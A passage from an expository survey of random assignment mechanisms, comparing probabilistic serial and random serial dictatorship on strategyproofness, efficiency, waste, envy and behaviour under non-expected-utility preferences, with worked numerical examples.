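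PS meets even the simplified standard, but so do some bad mechanisms. For example, a mechanism could give each of n agents a fixed object with probability (n − 1)/n and their reported last choice with probability 1/n. Anyone can gain by listing their favourite last, at every market size, but the gain goes to zero as n grows. Meeting the standard therefore doesn't rule out small gains from an obvious lie, whereas Kojima and Manea show that truthful reporting is exactly optimal under PS once there are enough copies of each object.

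Large markets also weaken the case for PS, because RSD improves too. Che and Kojima (2010) proved in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms* that the two mechanisms become equivalent as the number of copies of each object goes to infinity. In the limit, PS is no longer manipulable and RSD is no longer inefficient. Hosseini and colleagues report that when Parag Pathak compared the two using New York City school data, many students got a better lottery from PS, but the difference was small. The equivalence does not hold when there is only one copy of each object, as with individual dormitory rooms, which is also where PS is easiest to manipulate.

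### What people do, and what is at stake

The efficiency and fairness of PS depend on honest reports. Hugh-Jones, Kurino and Vanberg (2014), in *An experimental study on the incentives of the probabilistic serial mechanism*, gave laboratory participants simple assignment problems under PS, some with a theoretical incentive to misreport and some without. Participants rarely misreported where doing so was a Nash equilibrium, but they misreported to a significant degree where it brought no benefit.

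Theory would have predicted the opposite pattern. Under partial strategyproofness, the people who may gain by misreporting are those who are nearly indifferent and well informed. Most of them missed the opportunity, while others misreported without gaining. Hugh-Jones and colleagues conclude that PS may have trouble eliciting true preferences. The finding doesn't show that RSD would do better, since many participants in the Spanish school choice experiment also misreported under strategyproof mechanisms.

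Misreporting under PS can also persist in equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 in the running profile has utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 and reports b > a > c, while the other two are honest. Given the others' reports, none of the three can do better by changing their own. Agent 1 now has a one-third chance of b and would rather have a, while agent 2 has a one-half chance of a and would rather have b. If agent 1 gave agent 2 its one-third chance of b in return for a one-third chance of a, both would have lotteries that dominate their current ones, and agent 3 would be unaffected. PS never allows such a trade when all reports are honest. *An equilibrium analysis of the probabilistic serial mechanism* shows that such equilibria can violate both envy-freeness and ordinal efficiency, the standard that PS was designed to meet.

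The case for PS is therefore strongest when each object has several copies, few participants are nearly indifferent between objects, and participants know little about one another's reports. A university that allocates a few types of room, with dozens of each, might meet all three conditions. If the rooms are all different and the applicants are friends who have discussed their choices, lying is more likely to help an applicant, and the applicants are better able to find a lie that works. Hosseini and colleagues think RSD is perhaps the better choice in many cases, especially when there are no more participants than objects.

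Much of this depends on how close to one the degree of strategyproofness has to be. Mennle and Seuken leave that open and doubt that one answer fits every market. They suggest using surveys, or mechanisms in which people bid points, to estimate how strong participants' preferences are, and running experiments to test whether people lie less when the degree is higher.

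## Efficiency and fairness among strategyproof mechanisms

Every matching that RSD can produce is Pareto efficient, but all agents may prefer another lottery to RSD's. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a > b > c > d, and agents 3 and 4 rank b > a > c > d. The first two agents in the order always take a and b. Agent 1 gets a when choosing first, or when choosing second after agent 3 or 4, with total probability 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. Agent 1 gets b only when choosing second after agent 2, with probability 1/12.

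Suppose the organisers toss one coin to give a to agent 1 or 2, another to give b to agent 3 or 4, and let the two losers toss for c and d.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 under RSD | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agents 1 and 2 with coin tosses | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agents 3 and 4 under RSD | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agents 3 and 4 with coin tosses | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

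The coin tosses move 1/12 of each agent's probability from their second choice to their first, so all four agents prefer the coin tosses to RSD, whatever their utilities. In effect, agent 1 trades a small chance of b for agent 3's small chance of a. They can't make this trade after RSD draws the order, because agent 1 gets b only when agent 2 picks first and agent 1 picks second, which leaves agents 3 and 4 with c and d.

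A random assignment is *ordinally efficient* if no other random assignment stochastically dominates it for all agents. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) credits Bogomolnaia and Moulin with first noticing that RSD can violate ordinal efficiency.

If the organisers patched RSD by tossing the coins whenever the reports split in this way, the mechanism would no longer be strategyproof. Suppose agent 1's true ranking is a > c > b > d. An honest report leads to RSD, which gives agent 1 a with probability 5/12, c with 1/3 and d with 1/4. Reporting a > b > c > d triggers the coin tosses, which give a with probability 1/2, c with 1/4 and d with 1/4. Lying therefore moves 1/12 of probability from agent 1's second choice to its first. The organisers could try to remove this incentive by also raising the chance of a after the honest report, but that changes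 a second profile and can create new reasons to lie elsewhere.

### The impossibility theorem

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that no mechanism satisfies strategyproofness, ordinal efficiency and equal treatment of equals when there are at least four agents and as many objects as agents. Mennle and Seuken (2016), in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*, give a proof that derives what a mechanism with all three properties would have to do at eight preference profiles and shows that two of these requirements conflict.

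Agents 1 and 2 rank a > b > c > d throughout. The table gives the other two agents' reports and their probabilities of receiving a, b, c and d, as implied by the three properties.

| Profile | Agent 3 reports | Agent 3's chances | Agent 4 reports | Agent 4's chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c > d | 1/4 each | a > b > c > d | 1/4 each |
| 2 | a > b > c > d | 1/4, 1/4, 1/3, 1/6 | a > b > d > c | 1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2 |
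| 3 | a > b > c > d | 1/4, 1/3, 1/3, 1/12 | a > d > b > c | 1/4, 0, 0, 3/4 |
| 4 | a > b > d > c | 1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2 | a > b > d > c | 1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2 |
| 5 | a > b > d > c | 1/4, 1/3, 1/6, 1/4 | a > d > b > c | 1/4, 0, 0, 3/4 |
| 6 | b > a > c > d | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | a > b > c > d | 1/3, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 7 | b > a > c > d | 0, 7/12, 1/3, 1/12 | a > d > b > c | 1/3, 0, 0, 2/3 |
| 8 | b > a > d > c | 0, 7/12, at most 1/12, the rest | a > d > b > c | 1/3, 0, at most 1/12, the rest |

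In profile 1, equal treatment gives each agent a 1/4 chance of each object. In profile 2, agent 4 swaps c and d. Upper invariance keeps agent 4's chances of a and b at 1/4 each. If agent 4 had any chance of c, agents 1, 2 and 3 would have some chance of d, and both sides would gain by trading these chances. So agent 4 gets d with probability 1/2, and equal treatment divides the rest equally among the others.

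The same reasoning determines the assignments in profiles 3 and 4. Profile 5 results when agent 3 swaps c and d in profile 3, which leaves agent 3's chances of a and b at 1/4 and 1/3. It also results when agent 4 swaps b and d in profile 4, which leaves agent 4's chances of a and c at 1/4 and 0. Efficiency gives agent 4 no b, and therefore 3/4 of d. Agents 1 and 2 can't have any of d, because if either did, agent 3 would have none of c and would need 5/12 of d, but only 1/4 is left. Agent 3 therefore gets the remaining 1/4 of d, and 1/6 of c.

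A second path, through profiles 6 and 7, leads to profile 8. There, agents 1 and 2 each get a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 5/24, and efficiency again requires that they get none of d. Each must then get c with probability 11/24. Together they take 11/12 of c, so at most 1/12 remains for agent 3.

But profiles 5 and 8 differ only in how agent 3 ranks a and b. Lower invariance requires agent 3's chance of c to be the same in both, and it can't be both 1/6 and at most 1/12.

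With more than four agents, the proof adds one object for each additional agent, who ranks it first while everyone else ranks it last. An efficient mechanism must assign each added object to the agent who ranks it first with probability 1, so the contradiction among the first four agents remains.

The proof uses upper and lower invariance but not swap monotonicity, so giving up swap monotonicity alone doesn't help a designer who wants ordinal efficiency and equal treatment. PS gives up only lower invariance. Mennle and Seuken also show that no mechanism can give up only upper invariance if it must be ordinally efficient and nonbossy and ignore the names of agents and objects.

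With three agents and three objects, ex-post and ordinal efficiency coincide, so RSD has all three properties. The conflict can also disappear in larger markets if the agents' rankings are similar enough. *Random Assignments on Preference Domains with a Tier Structure* (Liu and Zeng, 2017) identifies such cases and shows that PS is then the only mechanism with the three properties. For example, suppose all four agents are known to prefer both a and b to both c and d. Under PS they all eat from the first pair until time 1/2 and from the second pair afterwards, whatever they report. Each half is then a problem with two objects, where PS is strategyproof. The misreport that made the patch fail required an agent to rank c above b, which these preferences rule out.

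### Buying chances with artificial money

The theorem concerns mechanisms that collect rankings. Collecting utilities allows mutually beneficial trades that rankings can't reveal. Suppose three agents all rank a > b > c, with these utilities:

- Agent 1: 1, 0.4 and 0
- Agent 2: 1, 0.2 and 0
- Agent 3: 1, 0.1 and 0

RSD gives each agent a one-third chance of every object. Agent 1 would give up some of its chance of a and c for a greater chance of b, and agent 3 would make the opposite trade.

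Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudomarket carries out such trades by having agents buy chances with equal budgets of artificial money. Suppose each agent has one unit of money and needs chances that add up to one. Demand then equals supply when c is free, a costs 2.50 and b costs 0.50. Agent 3 buys a 0.4 chance of a, the most it can afford, and a 0.6 chance of c. Agent 1 does better with a 0.25 chance of a and a 0.75 chance of b.

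Agent 2's preferences determine the price of b. Agent 1 doesn't buy all of b, because at any price below 1 they would have money left over for some of a. Someone else must buy the rest, and agent 2 is the next most interested. Agent 2 buys b only if its price is at most 0.2 times the price of a, because they value b 0.2 times as much as a. At prices of 0.50 for b and 2.50 for a, agent 2 is indifferent between spending on b and spending on a.

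Suppose agent 2 exaggerates and reports a utility of 1/3 for b. The price of b rises to 0.75 and the price of a falls to 2.25. Agent 1 now spends more on b and less on a, which leaves more of a for agent 2.

| | Chances of a, b, c when all are honest | Utility | Chances after agent 2's lie | True utility | Utility under RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.55 | 0.17, 0.83, 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
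| Agent 2 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39, 0.17, 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Agent 3 | 0.40, 0, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44, 0, 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Agent 2 gains by lying, so the pseudomarket isn't strategyproof. In this example, all three agents still do better after the lie than under RSD.

The gain from lying depends on moving prices, which gets harder as the number of agents grows. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2017) proves that this kind of pseudomarket gives agents an incentive to report truthfully in the limit, including in Hylland and Zeckhauser's original setting.

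Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that, with three or more agents, no mechanism that collects utilities combines strategyproofness, equal treatment of equals and *ex-ante efficiency*. A random assignment is ex-ante efficient if no other random assignment raises one agent's expected utility without lowering another's. This standard is more demanding than ordinal efficiency, for which the conflict starts at four agents.

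### When the utilities drop out

A designer could still collect utilities and accept less efficiency or less equality. But a strategyproof mechanism can make only limited use of utilities beyond the rankings they imply, and under some continuity conditions it can use only the rankings.

An agent with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 makes the same choices as one with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, prove that a strategyproof mechanism gives two such agents the same lottery in almost every case. The exceptions arise when an agent is indifferent between lotteries. In one of their examples, an agent who ranks a > b > c gets chances of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the utility gap between a and b is larger than the gap between b and c, and (0, 3/4, 1/4) if it is smaller. When the gaps are equal, the agent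 is indifferent between the two lotteries, so the mechanism can choose based on the size of the utilities. It gives (0, 3/4, 1/4) to the agent with 2, 1 and 0, and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) to the agent with 1, 0.5 and 0.

Two conditions tighten the result:

- *Cone continuity*: the lottery changes continuously with an agent's utilities as long as their ranking stays the same. A strategyproof mechanism with this property always gives the same lottery to agents whose utilities differ only in scale or by a constant.
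- *Uniform cone continuity*: the same, with uniform continuity within each ranking. A strategyproof mechanism with this property uses only the rankings.

The second result follows from the first. If two agents have utilities of (10, 9, 0) and (10, 2, 0), dividing all the numbers by a million makes the two sets of utilities almost identical, so uniform continuity requires the agents' lotteries to be almost identical too. The division doesn't change either lottery, so the original lotteries must also have been almost identical. The same argument works with any larger divisor, so the lotteries are exactly the same.

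Carroll calls uniform continuity a strong requirement and notes that a mechanism satisfying it across rankings as well as within them would have to ignore an agent's report. Ehlers and colleagues also need nonbossiness to extend their results from voting to assignment.

Heo and Manjunath's theorem for three agents and three objects assumes a weaker form of continuity, but requires ex-ante efficiency in addition to strategyproofness and nonbossiness. With utilities scaled to sum to one, the lottery has to change continuously only when a single agent's utilities change and that agent's ranking of the objects stays the same.

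An example shows what efficiency contributes. Suppose agent 1 has utilities of 1, t and 0 for a, b and c, and the mechanism gives them chances of

(1 − t²)/2 for a, t for b, and (1 − t)²/2 for c.

The other two agents share what is left equally, whatever they report. If agent 1 reports t′ instead of t, their expected utility is [1 + t² − (t − t′)²]/2, which is highest when t′ = t. If agent 1 has a different ranking, they get whichever they like best among these lotteries and a guarantee of c. This mechanism is strategyproof, nonbossy and continuous in Heo and Manjunath's sense, and it uses the utilities. But it isn't efficient, since agent 1 often doesn't get object a even when nobody else wants it.

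The proof uses efficiency to rule out assignments in which two agents could both gain by trading chances. Suppose two agents have the same utilities, with a > b > c, and one holds chances of both a and c while the other holds a chance of b. If the first agent's utility for b rises slightly, by continuity the chances hardly change. The first agent would now give up slightly more in chances of a and c to get b than the second agent needs as compensation, so the assignment isn't efficient. The two agents therefore can't hold those chances.

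Heo and Manjunath's conditions exclude every mechanism that treats equals equally. If a mechanism uses only rankings, equal treatment gives three agents who all rank a > b > c a one-third chance of each object, and the pseudomarket example shows that this can be inefficient. The theorem therefore covers mechanisms such as serial dictatorships, in which some agents have an advantage, but not RSD. It gives little reason to collect only rankings when the organisers want equal treatment.

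### Objects that nobody gets

If full efficiency is out of reach, a strategyproof mechanism might still improve on RSD. Whether one can depends partly on whether agents may refuse objects. RSD can then leave objects unused that someone would have liked. In their August 2026 paper, Basteck and Ehlers give an example with four agents and three objects, where each agent accepts only two:

- Agent 1: a > c
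- Agent 2: b > c
- Agents 3 and 4: b > a

Nobody takes c when agents 1 and 2 choose before agents 3 and 4, which happens in 4 of the 24 orders. Agent 1 gets nothing in 4 other orders, such as 4, 3, 2, 1, where agent 4 takes b, agent 3 takes a and agent 2 takes c. No single matching is wasteful, because agent 1 already has a whenever c is left over. But when the probabilities are taken over all the orders, agent 1 could have an extra 1/6 chance of c without reducing anyone's chance of getting any object.

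Erdil's *Strategy-proof stochastic assignment* shows that some strategyproof mechanism stochastically dominates RSD when agents may refuse objects. It also proves that any strategyproof improvement must assign more objects, rather than only reshuffle the same ones.

However, Martini proved in 2016 that every strategyproof mechanism with equal treatment of equals is wasteful at some profile, meaning that an agent might get a less preferred object, or nothing, while an object they prefer might go unassigned. Basteck and Ehlers use a narrower notion of waste, which counts only agents who might get nothing. Their measure, for an agent and an object the agent finds acceptable, is the smaller of the probability that the agent gets nothing and the probability that the object goes unassigned. In the example, this is 1/6.

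With at least four agents and three objects, every strategyproof and ex-post efficient mechanism with equal treatment of equals wastes at least 1/6 at some profile. RSD never wastes more than this if there are exactly four agents or exactly three objects, so no such mechanism has a lower worst-case waste in those cases. Some other mechanisms in this class do worse, and one wastes as much as 5/24. With fewer than four agents or fewer than three objects, RSD wastes nothing in this sense.

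An object that goes unassigned may be acceptable to several agents, each of whom is unlikely to be left with nothing. If the measure adds up those agents' probabilities of getting nothing, the minimum rises to 1/4, and RSD attains this minimum when there are three objects.

Both figures are for the worst profile and give little indication of how much a typical allocation would waste. They also do not limit total waste, because one large allocation can contain several separate copies of the four-agent problem, each of which adds to the total.

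Deferred acceptance with a separate random priority order for each object can waste less than RSD. At the profile above, it leaves c unassigned with probability 1/9 instead of 1/6, and with four agents and three objects its worst-case waste for a single agent and object is below 1/6. But it can produce inefficient matchings, and it can give two agents with the same first choice different chances of getting it. Suppose there are two objects, agent 1 ranks a > b, agent 2 accepts only a, and agent 3 ranks b > a. Agent 1 then gets a with probability 1/2 and agent 2 with probability 5/12. RSD always gives two such agents the same chance.

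### Is RSD the only candidate?

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that, for three agents and three objects, RSD is the only strategyproof and ex-post efficient mechanism that treats equals equally. For this result, two mechanisms count as the same if they give every agent the same chance of getting each object. For two decades, economists tried to extend the result to larger markets. Brandt and colleagues reduced the question for n agents and n objects to whether a certain matrix has rank n² · (n!)ⁿ, which is about 5.3 million for n = 4.

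Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, found that other mechanisms have the same three properties. Their counterexamples cover every market with at least five agents and five objects. In February 2026 Ben Zaquen and Holzman settled the remaining cases. They assume that everyone prefers any object to nothing and that there are at least two objects:

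| Number of agents | RSD is the only mechanism with the three properties |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | for any number of objects |
| 4 | only with exactly four objects |
| 5 or more | never |

Suppose there are four agents and two objects, a and b, and that agents 1 and 2 prefer a while agents 3 and 4 prefer b. With probability p, a mechanism gives a to agent 1 or 2 and b to agent 3 or 4, each chosen by a coin toss. Otherwise it gives both objects to one of the two pairs, chosen at random. For all other reports it uses RSD. For every p from 0 to 1, this mechanism is ex-post efficient and treats equals equally. It is also strategyproof, because an agent's chance of getting some object is always 1/2, and ranking the less preferred object first never raises the chance of getting the better one.

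RSD is the mechanism with p = 2/3, and PS is the mechanism with p = 1. So when there are two objects and every agent finds both acceptable, PS satisfies all the requirements of the impossibility theorem and gives everyone a better lottery than RSD. The patch from the opening example works here because agents have no third object to rank above b.

In larger markets, the alternatives are more elaborate. Ben Zaquen and Holzman start from a deterministic, efficient and strategyproof mechanism that becomes RSD when agents are assigned to its roles at random. They change its outcomes at a few profiles in a way that keeps it efficient and strategyproof, and then assign the roles at random again.

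These alternatives may be no better than RSD. Basteck and Ehlers study markets in which every agent receives an object, and mechanisms that satisfy *bounded invariance*, meaning that no one's chance of getting an object x changes when an agent reorders the objects they rank below x. RSD satisfies it because an agent picks an object ranked below x only if x is already taken. Basteck and Ehlers prove that no strategyproof mechanism with bounded invariance stochastically dominates RSD or any other ex-post efficient and strategyproof mechanism with bounded invariance. Switching from RSD to one of these mechanisms therefore always leaves some agent at some profile without a clear improvement.

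Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that even when bounded invariance is added to the three properties, mechanisms other than RSD satisfy them all, and that in sufficiently large markets some of these mechanisms are also nonbossy.

Stronger conditions do single it out. One is probabilistic monotonicity, combined with ex-post efficiency and equal treatment of equals. Basteck proves that either of these can take the place of probabilistic monotonicity:

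- *pairwise responsiveness*: when an agent swaps two adjacent objects, every matching that gives them neither object keeps its probability;
- strategyproofness together with a form of nonbossiness for each object: if an adjacent swap doesn't change an agent's chance of z, every matching that gives them z keeps its probability.

Pairwise responsiveness requires p = 2/3 in the example with two objects. When the agents split two against two, the matching that gives a to agent 2 and b to agent 3 has probability p/4. If agent 1 switches to preferring b, agent 2 is the only one who prefers a and gets it with probability 1/2. When agent 2 gets a, agents 1, 3 and 4 are equally likely to get b, so the matching has probability 1/6. Agent 1 gets nothing in this matching, so pairwise responsiveness requires its probability to stay the same, and p/4 = 1/6 gives p = 2/3.

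The condition excludes mechanisms that the agents would prefer, such as PS in this example. It is appealing because each matching responds predictably to the reports, so organisers who care only about agents' chances have less reason to insist on it.

Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, prove that RSD is the only obviously strategyproof mechanism that is Pareto efficient and satisfies equal treatment. Obvious strategyproofness strengthens strategyproofness by requiring that a mechanism's incentives be especially easy to see.

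### Envy

Equal treatment of equals protects only agents who submit identical rankings, which may be rare. *Envy-freeness* protects all agents by requiring each agent's lottery to stochastically dominate every other agent's lottery under the first agent's ranking.

A strategyproof mechanism with a fair draw need not be envy-free, even though an agent who envies another could have submitted the same ranking. *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Wikipedia article on RSD used to claim that such mechanisms must be envy-free. In the running profile with three agents, agent 2 ranks b > a > c and gets b with probability 1/2, a with 1/6 and c with 1/3. Agent 1 ranks a > b > c and gets a with probability 5/6 and c with 1/6. If agent 2's utilities for b, a and c are 1, 0.9 and 0, agent 2 values their own lottery at 0.65 and agent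 1's at 0.75, and so envies agent 1.

Agent 2 can't get agent 1's lottery by copying agent 1's ranking. Agent 1 does well because no other agent ranks *a* first. If agents 1 and 2 both rank *a* first, each gets *a* with probability 1/2, *b* with probability 1/6 and *c* with probability 1/3.

RSD guarantees every agent a lottery at least as good as an equal chance of each object. An agent who picks kth or earlier always gets one of their top k objects, because fewer than k objects have been taken, so every agent's chance of getting a top-k object is at least k/n.

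Nesterov proved in *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) that no strategyproof and ex-post efficient mechanism is envy-free. A strategyproof and ordinally efficient mechanism can't meet even the weaker requirement that every agent get a lottery at least as good as an equal chance of each object. Random serial dictatorship (RSD) meets this requirement.

*Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2021) shows that envy-freeness also rules out a much weaker form of efficiency. With three or more agents, no strategyproof and envy-free mechanism always gives every agent their favourite object when those favourites all differ. If the mechanism also never leaves an agent with nothing while an acceptable object goes unused, it can guarantee each agent their favourite in such cases with probability at most 2/n, where n is the number of agents.

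One mechanism reaches this limit. The organisers pick one agent at random, who takes their favourite object, and distribute the remaining objects at random among the other agents, regardless of preferences. An agent's report matters only if they are picked, so honesty is optimal. Nobody envies anyone, because two agents with different favourites differ only in their chances of getting those two objects, and each has the higher chance of getting their own favourite. When all n favourites differ, an agent gets theirs with probability 1/n by being picked and another 1/n through the random distribution. The total is 2/3 for three agents but only 2 percent for a hundred, whereas RSD would give all hundred their favourites for certain.

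Allowing some waste helps a little in small groups. For three agents, Basteck and Ehlers construct a strategyproof and envy-free mechanism that leaves each agent with nothing with probability 1/6. When the agents have different favourites, each gets their favourite with probability 5/6. No strategyproof and envy-free mechanism can raise this probability above 17/18, and the limit never rises as the number of agents grows, so some inefficiency is unavoidable in larger groups too.

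An organiser can instead accept some envy and ask how large it can get. Connor and colleagues measure it by the *envy ratio*, an agent's expected value for another agent's lottery divided by their expected value for their own. In the running profile, in the limit as agent 2's utility for a approaches their utility for b, agent 2 values agent 1's lottery at 5/6 and their own at 2/3, so the envy ratio is 5/4.

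The ratio can't exceed 2 under RSD. Each order in which agent A chooses before agent B has a counterpart in which the two trade places. In the order where A chooses before B, A gets an object they value at least as much as the one B gets. A also values it at least as much as the object B gets in the counterpart, because B then chooses from the same objects that A had. Across the two orders, B's objects are therefore worth at most twice as much to A as A's own.

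Connor and colleagues proved in July 2026 that the exact limit is √2, or about 1.41. Earlier examples had shown that the ratio can get close to this limit. The measure requires non-negative values and is most severe when the worst object is worth nothing. If agent 2 valued c at 1, a at 1.9 and b at 2, the gap between the two lotteries in the running profile would still be 0.10, but the ratio would be only 1.06.

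The limit remains √2 when agents pick objects over several rounds and the organisers redraw the order each round, provided that agents pick honestly and value a bundle at the sum of its objects' values. If the organisers keep one order for all rounds, the worst ratio is between 1.5 and about 1.71.

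## Agents who do not maximise expected utility, and how people report in experiments

The case for strategyproofness assumes that people compare lotteries by expected utility and recognise that reporting truthfully is their best strategy. Both assumptions often fail, though the first matters less than one might expect.

### Preferences that respect stochastic dominance

The best-known evidence against expected utility is a paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Suppose an agent ranks a > b > c and can have either b for certain or a lottery that gives a with probability 10 percent, b with 89 percent and c with 1 percent. Cautious people often take b. Now suppose the agent chooses between an 11 percent chance of b and a 10 percent chance of a, and gets c otherwise in either case. Many of the same people take the chance of a. If u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0, the first choice requires u(b) to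 be at least 10/11 and the second requires it to be at most 10/11. Expected utility therefore can't explain a strict preference in both cases.

*Rank-dependent utility* can represent both preferences. It takes the staircase formula for expected utility, in which Fₖ is the chance of getting one of the agent's top k objects, and replaces each Fₖ with w(Fₖ). The function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1 and gives the weight the agent puts on a chance of each size. With w(p) = p² and u(b) = 0.5, the agent prefers b for certain (0.5) to the first lottery (0.495), and also prefers the 10 percent chance of a (0.010) to the 11 percent chance of b (0.006).

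This agent still has no reason to lie under a strategyproof mechanism. Truthful reporting makes every Fₖ at least as large as any lie does, and w is increasing, so every w(Fₖ) is at least as large too. In the running profile, agent 1 with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 values the RSD lottery from truthful reporting at 0.69 and the lottery from reporting b > a > c at 0.65. Carroll observed that anyone who never prefers a lottery to one that dominates it also has no reason to lie.

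Under the probabilistic serial mechanism (PS), how people weigh probabilities affects what they report. With w(p) = p², agent 1 in the running profile gains from falsely reporting b > a > c when u(b) is above about 0.70, compared with 0.75 under expected utility. A designer who wants to predict who will lie therefore needs to know w as well as u.

### Agents who ask which lottery will probably win

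Other people may not attach numbers to objects. Under *pairwise comparison* (PC), an agent imagines drawing once from each of two lotteries and prefers the one that is more likely to give the better object. An agent who prefers a to b and b to c would therefore take a 60 percent chance of a and a 40 percent chance of c over b for certain, however bad c is.

These preferences can go round in circles. Brandt (2026), in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility*, gives an example for an agent who ranks a > b > c > d:

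- Lottery p gives c for certain.
- Lottery q gives a with probability 2/5 and d with 3/5.
- Lottery r gives b with probability 3/5 and d with 2/5.

The agent prefers p to q, because c beats d three times in five. They prefer q to r, because q wins with probability 0.40 and r with probability 0.36. But they also prefer r to p, because b beats c three times in five. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

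Strategyproofness protects even these agents. Suppose lottery X dominates lottery Y, and let Y′ be a second, independent draw from Y. Whatever object Y gives, X is at least as likely as Y′ to give something better, and no more likely to give something worse. Since Y and Y′ are equally likely to beat each other, X beats Y at least as often as Y beats X. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, trace this implication to a result by Peter Fishburn. So the honest lottery does at least as well in a pairwise comparison with any lottery from lying, even if the agent cannot rank the lies against each other.

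According to Brandt, PC agents can gain by lying under PS when there are at least five agents. The running profile has only three. There, an object drawn from the honest PS lottery is better than one drawn from the lottery after the usual lie with probability 9/24 and worse with probability 5/24. A PC agent would therefore be honest, unlike an expected-utility maximiser who thinks b is nearly as good as a.

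A designer who was sure that everybody compared lotteries in this way could require a weaker form of strategyproofness, since truthful reporting would have to be optimal for only one kind of agent per ranking. It is unclear how much this would help. The corresponding standard of efficiency is stricter than ordinal efficiency, and PS fails it. Becker and colleagues cite simulations in which all agents strictly preferred some other random assignment to the one from PS in more than a quarter of profiles with four agents and more than 90 percent with seven. RSD failed even more often.

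Becker and colleagues extend Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudomarket to these preferences and show that the extended mechanism is efficient and envy-free when agents compare lotteries pairwise (PC). Like the original, it isn't strategyproof. They conjecture that no mechanism for strict rankings can combine PC-efficiency, strategyproofness for PC agents and equal treatment of equals. For voting by lottery, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong proved a similar impossibility with four or more alternatives and showed that it does not hold with three.

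People may also be unable to compare most lotteries. Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013), in *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, describe someone who prefers one lottery to another only if, apart from what the two have in common, every possible outcome of the first is better than every possible outcome of the second. A lottery that is better in this sense also dominates the other, so under a strategyproof mechanism this person never prefers the lottery from lying to the one from telling the truth.

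### Avoiding a long shot

Some people prefer dominated lotteries. For example, a student might leave a famous university off an application form to avoid disappointment. In the theory of *expectations-based loss aversion*, people compare what they get with what they expected, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

Suppose ten agents share ten objects under RSD. Agent 1 ranks a first and b second, while the other nine all rank a first and b last. If agent 1 reports truthfully, they get a with probability 1/10, when they choose first, and b otherwise. If they instead report b as their first choice, they get b for certain.

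Let a be worth 10 and b be worth 6, and suppose that losses hurt three times as much as gains please. The honest lottery has an expected utility of 6.4. The agent's feelings about the result also count:

- With probability 1/10 the agent gets a. They had a 9/10 chance of b, so the pleasant surprise is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.
- With probability 9/10 the agent gets b. They had a 1/10 chance of a, so the disappointment costs 3 × 0.1 × 4 = 1.2.

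On average these feelings add 0.36 and subtract 1.08, which lowers the total to 5.68. Ranking b first gives 6 for certain, so agent 1 prefers to lie. If losses hurt only twice as much as equal gains please, reporting truthfully is worth 6.04 and agent 1 does so.

Let λ be how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain, and p the chance of the long shot. In examples of this kind, the agent does better by lying when λ is above 1 + 1/(1 − p). The threshold is about 2.1 for a 1/10 chance, 3 for an even chance and 11 for a 9/10 chance. The difference in value between a and b doesn't matter, because it scales gains and losses equally.

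This kind of loss aversion also fits the staircase formula. Each Fₖ becomes

Fₖ − (λ − 1) · Fₖ · (1 − Fₖ).

When λ is at most 2, this expression increases as Fₖ goes from 0 to 1, so the agent respects dominance and reports honestly under every strategyproof mechanism. When λ is above 2, the expression first falls and then rises, so the agent prefers no chance of something good to a small chance of it.

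The agent has a reason to lie only if their expectations adjust to the report. If they had formed expectations earlier and couldn't change them, a better object would always feel better. Their feelings would then be part of a utility function consistent with their true ranking, and honesty would be optimal. For the same reason, an agent who would rather not rank object a first on a form would still take a if offered it.

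Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, argue that some apparent mistakes are partly intentional because participants are loss-averse. They reanalysed data from earlier RSD experiments and found that a model with loss aversion fitted better than one without it. The loss aversion in the fitted model was no stronger than the level economists use to explain ordinary caution about risk.

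### When honesty is obviously best

Even an agent with ordinary preferences has to recognise that honesty is optimal. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposed a test of how easy this is to recognise. The test compares the honest strategy with each alternative from the first point at which they require different actions. Honesty is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible result from that point on is always at least as good as the alternative's best possible result. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if honesty is obviously dominant for every agent.

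Random serial dictatorship (RSD) is obviously strategyproof when agents choose in person, one after another. Each agent acts only once and gets the object they take, so the worst result of honestly taking their favourite remaining object is better than the best result of taking any other.

RSD fails the test when agents submit rankings. When an agent chooses which list to submit, the honest list a > b > c could still lead to c, if the agent chooses last, and the false list b > a > c could lead to b or even a. To see that honesty is better, the agent has to compare the two lists order by order, as in the table for the running profile. Publishing the order before agents report would help only some of them. With three agents, the second to choose may get b by reporting honestly, whereas the false list brings a if the first agent has taken b.

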